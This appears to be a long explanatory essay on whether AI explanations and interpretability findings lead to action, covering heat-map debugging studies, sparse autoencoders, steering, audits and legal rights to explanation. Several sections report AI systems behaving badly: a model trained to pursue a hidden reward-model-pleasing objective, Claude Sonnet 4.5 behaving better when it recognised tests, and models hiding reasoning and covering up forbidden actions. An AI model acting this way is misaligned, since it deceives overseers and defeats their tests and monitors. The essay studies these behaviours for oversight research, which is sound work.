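Researchers can measure whether explanations expose faults by building a fault into a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a model to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures without animals. Heat maps from several methods, including LIME and SHAP, correctly highlighted the background.

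The heat maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels on a tenth of the training pictures, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. The heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a model that had learned the correct label, so a developer could not have used the heat maps to find the bad labels.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models. The testers saw dog photographs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. When the model relied on backgrounds, most testers noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Their median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, and some still recommended the model. The testers firmly rejected models with mislabelled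 training data, but mainly because they saw that the predictions were wrong.

These testers had a map that pointed at the fault, and many saw it but were not sure what to conclude. Developers often face a harder problem, because they don't know which pictures would reveal the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One model estimated the age of a child's bones. The researchers had added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. In other tests, they added stripes or blurred the background instead.

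Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they often did so even for a healthy model that ignored it. An engineer who treated every highlighted tag as proof of a fault would therefore have rejected some healthy models. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on blur, which affects the whole background and leaves no distinct object to highlight.

If the engineer looks only at X-rays without the tag, the heat maps can't highlight it, but they can still differ from those a healthy model would produce. In the bone-age test, three of the four heat map methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and healthy models, by the paper's own rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and healthy models, and presents a more optimistic view of whether some methods can reveal an unknown fault. But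 an engineer who doesn't suspect a fault has no healthy copy of the model for comparison. Even two healthy models trained separately might produce different maps.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether models that identified dog breeds were ready for use. The researchers warned some of them that a model might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. One was a heat map. Another, called TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. The third listed the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

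| Explanation | Healthy model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. This is a little harsh, since even without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. A developer who moves from approval to doubt might investigate further. But showing people the influential training pictures also lowered their rating of the healthy model, so it made them warier without helping them tell the models apart.

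TCAV did best when participants had a warning, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. But it can test only for concepts the user has thought of, so it helps little with a fault nobody suspects.

A developer who already suspects the tag may not need an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that they had planted the fault by adding the tag to other pictures and counting how often the model switched to the answer associated with it. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and healthy if it switched less than 10%. Any developer can run this test, and the result is easier to interpret than a heat map.

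Post-hoc explanations are therefore most needed for unsuspected faults, where they did worst in these experiments. The readable pneumonia model did better because its graphs showed its behaviour across all patients and were labelled with names that doctors recognised. Someone reading through the graphs would see the one for asthma even if they had not thought to check it. A heat map covers only one picture, so the reader has to work out what the highlighted patch has in common with patches in other pictures.

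These experiments used fairly small image models and a few kinds of fault, so newer methods or other types of data could give different results. Someone looking through the training images would also have had a good chance of seeing the tag, because it was on every X-ray from the younger children.

### When explanations disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the methods can produce different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

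Suppose a lender's model adds 1 point for each £1,000 of income and 2 points for each year in the applicant's current job. It subtracts 3 points for each £1,000 of debt and 10 for each missed payment. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, while a simpler method reports how much the score would change if one input rose by one unit.

| Input | Applicant | Average | SHAP contribution | SHAP rank | Effect of one more unit | Rank by that effect |
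|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£1,000s) | 45 | 30 | +15 | 1 | +1 | 4 |
| Years in job | 2 | 8 | −12 | 2 | +2 | 3 |
| Debt (£1,000s) | 12 | 10 | −6 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 4 | −10 | 1 |

Both methods describe the model correctly, even though their rankings are exact opposites and they seem to differ on whether years in the job count for or against the applicant. The applicant has lost points by having a newer job than most people, and would gain points by staying longer. SHAP is better for explaining why this applicant's score differs from the average, and the other method is better for predicting what one more missed payment would do.

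Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' complaints into measures of disagreement. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. In the loan example, the two explanations share none of their top two inputs, so feature agreement is 0. They share two of their top three, debt and years in job, so it is 2/3. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared input only if it is in the same position in both explanations, and is 0 in both cases. The measures ignore the size of the contributions because 24 of the 25 data scientists thought different methods' numbers were not comparable.

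Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. These disagreements can affect decisions. One interviewee had seen one method indicate that a bankruptcy pushed a model towards refusing a loan, and another indicate that it pushed the model away from refusing. The interviewee would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

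The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The figure is rough because so few people took part, but the finding is consistent with the later survey, in which people often chose a method because it was popular or easy to use.

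*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare developers some confusion, but agreement is not evidence of correctness, since two methods can agree and both miss the hospital tag. In the loan example, the methods disagree because they answer different questions, so a developer who made them agree would lose one of the answers.

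### One test for one fault

Some researchers suggest that developers should treat explanation methods as doctors treat diagnostic tests. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither shows whether the patient is healthy overall. Similarly, a developer would use an explanation method to look for one particular fault, and only after someone had shown that the method could find it.

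Suppose a developer worries about a model that finds tennis rackets in photographs. "Debug the model" is too vague a task for testing an explanation method, so the developer might talk to a researcher and narrow it to whether the model relies on the player who usually appears with the racket. They would first check that no ordinary test could answer this question. Then they would choose an explanation method and try it on models they had built with and without the fault. Finally, they would ask data scientists to identify the faulty models using the method's explanations.

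This proposal meets Lipton's demand that a post-hoc explanation have a clear objective and evidence of achieving it. It would also help when explanation methods disagree, because the developer would choose the one that had worked best for the fault in question. However, someone has to name the fault in advance, so a set of tested diagnostics could cover common faults but might still miss one that nobody had thought of.

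If researchers treated explanations as diagnostics, they would also have to report false alarms. Suppose that one model in ten relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, and that engineers who read the heat maps raise an alarm for 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 models, they would raise 8 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be wrong. Rejecting every flagged model would therefore discard 27 healthy ones. Engineers could instead check each alarm by pasting the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and counting the changed predictions. This could quickly clear the healthy models and would still catch eight of the ten faulty ones.

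## Are findings about the inside of large language models acted on?

A heat map relates a model's output to its input. Many researchers now study the internal activity between the two in large language models. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into features that people can try to name. Lipton's question about earlier explanations applies to this work too. If researchers discover that a feature responds to requests for medical advice, someone still has to say what a developer should do about it.

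Developers have seldom acted on findings about the inside of large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), which accompanies Orgad and colleagues' paper, notes that hundreds of interpretability papers appear every year but rarely lead to changes in models, training, deployment or policy. Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues (2024), which found that other papers often cite interpretability research, but mostly for its ideas. Few citations credit it with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. Citations miss some practical uses, because an engineer who uses a finding to fix a product may never write a paper about it.

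### Why findings stay in papers

Orgad and colleagues argue that findings go unused partly because of how research is rewarded. Conferences accept papers on new methods even if nobody has used the methods for anything, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on a shared test. Research on the inside of models has few agreed tests, so a method can become popular without doing anything better than other methods.

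The experiments are also often too simple. Many studies look at how a small model picks a single next word, whereas people use large models to write long answers. Researchers also tend to compare their methods with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", but a developer wants to know whether a method works better than rewriting the model's instructions or training it a little more.

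Even a useful method may be hard to adopt. It usually requires specialised software and a good understanding of how the network works. It also requires the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Companies keep the weights of most of their strongest models private, so outside researchers can't examine the models that worry people most. A few companies that use AI are trying these methods. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two Barclays analysts about the bank's approach to monitoring AI through its internal workings. But most known cases in which a finding affected a decision come from the companies that build the models.

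Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Because one objection was enough to count a paper, the share could be this high even if each reviewer rarely objected. If every paper had three reviewers and each independently objected to 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would receive an objection. But these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop about practical use, so papers elsewhere may well be less actionable.

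A more basic reason for developers to be cautious is that a finding may not be real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, feature attributions, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of a network whose weights are still random, even though such a network has learned nothing.

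Lipton warned that plausible explanations can mislead, and this is an extreme example. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Orgad and colleagues suggest checking a finding by acting on it, because getting the predicted result makes the finding less likely to be an accident of the analysis.

### Steering a model

One way to act on these findings is to steer a model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs to change its output. Suppose a layer's activity consists of just two numbers, which average 5 and 2 when the model processes text about horses, and 1 and 2 when it processes any other text. The difference is 4 and 0. If a developer adds this difference to the layer's activity while the model answers a question about holidays, the answer should shift towards the topic of horses. Adding too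 much will probably produce nonsense. A sparse autoencoder supplies such a direction for every feature, so developers don't have to collect texts about horses first.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested whether this works better than simpler methods. It includes 500 concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma 2, an open-weight language model from Google. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

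Instructing the model to include the concept worked best, with an average score of about 0.9 out of 2. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, came second. Sparse autoencoder features scored below 0.2, a poor result, especially because the concepts came from the autoencoder.

However, the features may have had the wrong labels. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may not describe what the model writes when someone strengthens that feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, which learns from labelled examples. With these features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen call their result a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*.

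It is only partial because part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they find concepts without labelled examples, and a developer who has such examples could use them for fine-tuning instead. Matching LoRA also doesn't mean beating a plain instruction, which did better than LoRA in the original tests.

Other methods have also narrowed the gap. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.867 on the same 500 concepts for a shift adapter, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since its interval (0.021 to 0.072) excludes zero. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models using individual neurons, the network's basic units. This worked about as well as trained methods and needed no extra training or labels.

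A benchmark of this kind favours instructions, because it tests something the model will readily do when told, such as talk about horses. Instructions are less useful when the model may not follow them or when the developer doesn't know what to ask for. For instance, telling a model that it is not being tested might make it more likely to treat the situation as a test. Steering could still be the better choice in such cases.

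### Google DeepMind's disappointment

A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tried them on practical tasks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the work went wrong because the team had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a network's activity from a few active features. This accuracy improved, but nobody knew how high it had to be before the features became useful.

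The practical tasks were more informative. One was to classify text, for example to spot harmful requests. The usual tool is a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected a probe built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns, but it generally did no better. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon.

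An ordinary probe also uses the model's internal activity, but nobody has to understand what the probe has learned. A developer can therefore benefit from that activity without any explanation of it. This makes the probe a fair baseline for sparse autoencoders, and it is hard to beat. In a similar comparison in 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they used detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

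Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the examples it learns from. If Nanda and colleagues are right, sparse autoencoders would help most with unsuspected faults, where heat maps did badly in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

Shone and Dunlap used the neurons to make one such discovery. They examined models that had been through unlearning and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. Without further checks, a company that wants to publish such a model's weights might conclude that it is safe to do so because the model gives fewer correct answers on a test of hazardous knowledge. The company could also detect the hidden knowledge without looking inside the model, by training it a little more and seeing whether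 the correct answers come back.

### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether investigators could discover a fault in a language model without being told what it was. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second system that scores their answers, and reward models have flaws. The team trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to write whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, even if the user would not want it. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong.

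Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data all discovered the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not discover the objective.

This shows that investigators with full access can find a fault that nobody has described to them. It doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed, because the three successful teams also had the training data. That data included documents describing the reward models' supposed flaws, so a team could have found the answer by searching the text well. To measure what the autoencoder added, Marks and colleagues would have needed more than four teams, including some that had everything except the autoencoder.

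Guo and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a much simpler audit, based on the exercise at Anthropic. They trained one model on a set of internet comments that included toxic ones and another on comments that did not. The auditor, which was a language model (Qwen3-14B) rather than a person, had to say which kind of model was responding to a given comment. The explanation listed one to five of the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most.

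| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The stand-in was right about four percentage points more often with five features than with none. Guo and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same lists. Three features already contained almost all the useful information, so the stand-in failed to use much of the information it was given. They suggest that training auditors to read the features might close some of the gap between the stand-in and the ideal reasoner. Nobody has tested whether human auditors would do better or worse than Qwen.

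An improvement of four percentage points could still be useful, because a real auditor could judge a model from many comments rather than one. Suppose an auditor is right 50% of the time without the features and 54% with them, whichever kind of model it is. If the auditor goes by the majority of 101 judgements, and the mistakes are independent, the verdict will be right about 79% of the time. With 1,001 judgements it will be right about 99% of the time, while an auditor without the features would still be right only half the time. In practice the same misleading feature would probably cause many of the mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

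Newer tools have produced stronger results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words, and a second copy to rebuild the state from the description. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the more information the description must contain. They gave this tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, one trained to behave in ways its developers would not want. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed even without the model's training data, which removes the main doubt about the 2025 exercise. Here too, though, the investigators were AI systems and someone had planted the fault. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that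 had received extra training.

### Before a model's release

Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models to assess them before release. Nanda and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and when it did, it chose the most ethical action. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

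Without steering, Anthropic would have had a perfect score that it had good reason to distrust. It could suspect the score without looking inside the model, because the drop was surprising and the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was in a test. Steering gave an estimate of how the model might behave when less aware of the test. The estimate could be too low, because subtracting the direction only partly removed that awareness. It also describes behaviour in tests designed to reveal misconduct, so it does not mean that 8% of ordinary conversations would go wrong.

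The finding clearly changed what Anthropic believed about the model. Its effect on the company's decisions is less clear, since Anthropic went on to release Sonnet 4.5. A figure of 8% might have led the company to improve its tests or train the next model differently, and those would be actions in Orgad and colleagues' sense if the company would not otherwise have taken them.

Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method was simple and that steering was more effective here than complex methods. The team needed only a direction that it could subtract, not a full account of how the model recognised tests.

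The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 included the tool that puts internal states into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it helped them diagnose safety-relevant behaviours. It also revealed cases in which neither the model's answers nor its written reasoning showed its belief that it was being tested. More realistic tests might have exposed the problem by changing the model's behaviour, but they would not have revealed the reason for the change.

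The descriptions are not always trustworthy, because training rewards them for helping the second copy rebuild the state, not directly for being readable or true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the tool can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a phrase to the part of the internal state that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. An investigator who used the descriptions to decide where to look, and then checked them, would lose only time if one was wrong.

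### What grandmasters and designers learned

People can also act on a finding without changing the model. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. AlphaZero is not a language model, but the researchers used a method similar to those used on language models. They looked for directions in its internal activity that corresponded to ideas seldom found in human games, and kept the ones that another version of the program could learn from examples. Then they picked chess positions that illustrated each idea.

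Four grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the beginning.

Unlike most of the other cases, this one includes a record of what the players decided beforehand. But all four players went through the same stages, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from seeing a stronger player's moves in any set of unusual positions. Chess players have long studied computers' moves without knowing how the computers work internally. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions would have shown whether the researchers' choice of positions mattered.

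Orgad and colleagues also describe a finding that influenced model design. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found parts of language models that locate an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. If a document has mentioned "Marie Curie" once, this mechanism helps the model write "Curie" after the next "Marie". State-space models, a different type of network, lacked such a mechanism. This influenced the design of Mamba, a state-space model that selects what to store based on its input. Mamba's designers also tested it on a copying task of this kind. They might have noticed from ordinary tests that older state-space models were bad at copying, but they learned from the finding what kind of copying mattered.

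Their example from robotics is easier to measure. Agia and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each human demonstration had helped or harmed a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and got the best results to date with 33% of the original training data. A developer can check a result like this by running the robot, without having to trust the explanation that led to it.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that these successes are a small fraction of the literature. They write that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that looking inside a model works better than the alternatives. They expect the evidence to improve as researchers include ordinary methods in their comparisons.

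### The practical turn

Two of the best-known teams have since changed what they work on. The DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on safety problems. Nanda and colleagues want every project to have a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run now and that tracks progress towards the real goal. They also recommend starting with the simplest method, such as giving the model instructions or reading its written reasoning, and inventing a new one only when simple methods fail.

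This is close to what Lipton asked for in 2016, but it also requires a method to do better than a simpler alternative. Krishnan made a similar criticism of interpretability.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that Nanda and colleagues never explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal. Nanda and colleagues' own example gives the objection some force. Anthropic used alignment tests as a proxy for good behaviour, and the tests stopped working when the model learned to recognise them. Someone noticed because the result was implausibly good. If the measured rate of bad behaviour had fallen from 8% to 5%, Anthropic might have mistaken the drop for progress.

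*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that comparing methods with simple alternatives favours whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This seems to describe the effect fairly, but whether the effect is a fault depends on how much understanding is worth for its own sake. Some researchers, such as David Bau, defend research driven by curiosity, with no planned use.

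Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on a long-term attempt to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more time to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic work on how models think.

Some of Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the research. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works through a problem, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems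 and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

These developments make internal evidence more valuable because they make the main alternative, reading the model's written reasoning, less reliable. A monitor that reads the text may catch nearly everything when a model writes down all its reasoning, but when the model leaves some out, even a fairly unreliable internal method may catch something the text omits. The earlier comparisons, in which simple methods often performed better, may therefore understate how useful internal methods will be for newer models.

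Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that turn their internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their contribution depends on how many incidents they catch that other monitors miss. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor reading its written output catches 80 of these incidents. An internal monitor that catches 60 adds only 5 if 55 of them are among the 80, but it adds 15 if 45 are. Anthropic could count the incidents that only the internal monitor flagged, and how many of those led someone to stop the model or change its training.

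## Must an explanation lead to action to be worth having?

People who judge an internal monitor by the incidents it helps to stop assume that an explanation is worth having only if it improves a decision. Some critics accept this standard and conclude that practitioners should instead rely on thorough testing or a model they can read. Others reject it because they think people have a right to reasons, or because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful.

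### Testing the model instead

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine should judge a model as it judges a drug, by how well it performs in rigorous tests. London also thought plausible explanations could do harm. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they had a convincing theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Trials later showed they were wrong. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because its explanations sounded sensible could also harm patients.

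London wanted regulators to approve each model for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. In London's view, the model that rated asthmatic pneumonia patients as low risk was not biased, because it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. But the researchers on that project noticed the danger by reading a rule, so people can also use a readable model to notice when they are about to apply it to the wrong task.

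Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar position in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. As Kahn reports, they called it a "false hope" that current explanations would create trust. They argued that a doctor who sees a heat map over part of a lung tends to assume that the model used whatever she would have looked at, and that she cannot tell whether a surprising explanation reflects an error or a discovery. They object to explanations of individual predictions, but accept that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general, which is closer to what an engineer or auditor needs.

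The main difficulty with relying on tests is that their results apply only to conditions like the ones tested. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients who are not on dialysis but only 50% of those who are. It will be right about 89% of the time in a trial where 2% of patients are on dialysis, but 66% of the time on a kidney ward where 60% are. An explanation might show a doctor on that ward that the model has treated a high level of creatinine, a waste product, as a sign of sudden illness, when that level is normal for her patient.

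Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, make this kind of reply. They point out that patients in trials often differ from those in ordinary practice and that trial results go out of date. They also think a complex model is less like a drug than like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because the operator has to know how it can go wrong. They see no need to choose between testing and explanation. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial.

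London could answer that the hospital should also test the model on the kidney ward. That would work for groups someone has thought of, but no hospital can run a trial for every kind of patient. Explanations could help with the rest if doctors noticed from them what was wrong, though heat maps did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models. Cinà and colleagues argue that doctors can check named inputs such as blood glucose more easily than a patch of an image, which is plausible but also needs testing.

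Lipton would agree with much of the case for testing, but he thought people ask for explanations because accuracy figures leave out things they care about. London favors testing for those things directly, which works well for comparing error rates between ethnic groups but is less useful to someone who wants to dispute a particular refusal.

### Using a model people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which ones.

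This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, as LIME's do. SHAP's contributions can be exactly right about the comparison they make, but they leave out most of what a complicated model does. Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg used a theorem to make a similar point. An extended version of SHAP can describe a model fully, but only if it includes every combination of inputs that the model treats jointly. For a model with 20 inputs, that takes 20 numbers if their effects simply add up, but it may take more than a million if all the inputs can interact.

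Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. A short list of rules was about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

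A judge who reads these rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is, and can take that into account. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know that. A long form also leaves more room for error. If staff mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful, such as age or income. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would default on a loan and then explain it, but readable models predicted defaults just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Reading the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance more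 than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin suggests this is because many models often fit limited data about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a readable one. Her argument is a conjecture about how often such sets are large, so it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task.

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) used a randomised trial of a $10 discount, involving 176,961 households, to work out which customers a retailer should send it to. The best readable rule, limited to one sentence with three clauses, would have earned 7.5% less than the best opaque policy, or 23 cents less per customer, but 16% more than sending the discount to everyone.

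These are estimates from past data, not profits the retailer made. A one-sentence rule is also much simpler than most readable models, so a points score might have lost less. One of Zhang's results even supports Rudin's advice, since learning the rule directly from the data was more profitable than building the opaque policy first and then simplifying it.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model can also depend on how people measure it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable and opaque models for finding Portuguese students at risk of failing and for estimating house prices in Washington State. Overall, the two kinds were about equally accurate. The opaque models did better only on a measure suited to the task, such as how many cases were correct among the quarter they ranked highest. That measure would matter to a school that can afford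 extra lessons for only a quarter of its students.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. They asked participants to predict a model's output and name the input that mattered most, and found no significant advantage for readable models. When participants saw a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a prediction, they often named the input at the top whether or not it mattered most.

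A readable model therefore still has to improve decisions. The people who estimated apartment prices and the allocators at Tapestry could read their models but still misjudged when to overrule them. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same.

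Rudin proposes a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. This seems a sensible minimum, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using a readable model for each task. But it would help little with language models, because nobody has a readable substitute for them. For example, no scoring system that adds up points can work through a hard medical case as Microsoft's diagnostic system does.

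Rudin disagrees with Lipton about post-hoc explanations, which he thought could be useful without revealing how a model works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is closer to Lipton, arguing that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The experiments with clinicians only weakly support the claim about accuracy. Rudin does accept Lipton's demand for a purpose, since she thinks each field must define what makes a model readable for its own needs. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity in medicine as a problem only when it interferes with two purposes, making sure a model works for new patients and helping clinicians use it well.

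### Reasons for the person affected

A bank might owe a rejected applicant an explanation even if the explanation would not help the loan officer. European law partly reflects this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person can generally contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

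The article itself doesn't mention an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the word appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without the same legal force. But other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of this phrase in case C-203/22. An Austrian customer had asked the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet about the logic behind an automated assessment. The court decided that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets people understand which of their data it used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court also suggested telling people how much different data would have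 changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

If a company believes that explaining how a credit score works would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarizes the EU court's ruling as saying that people should get enough information to exercise their rights effectively.

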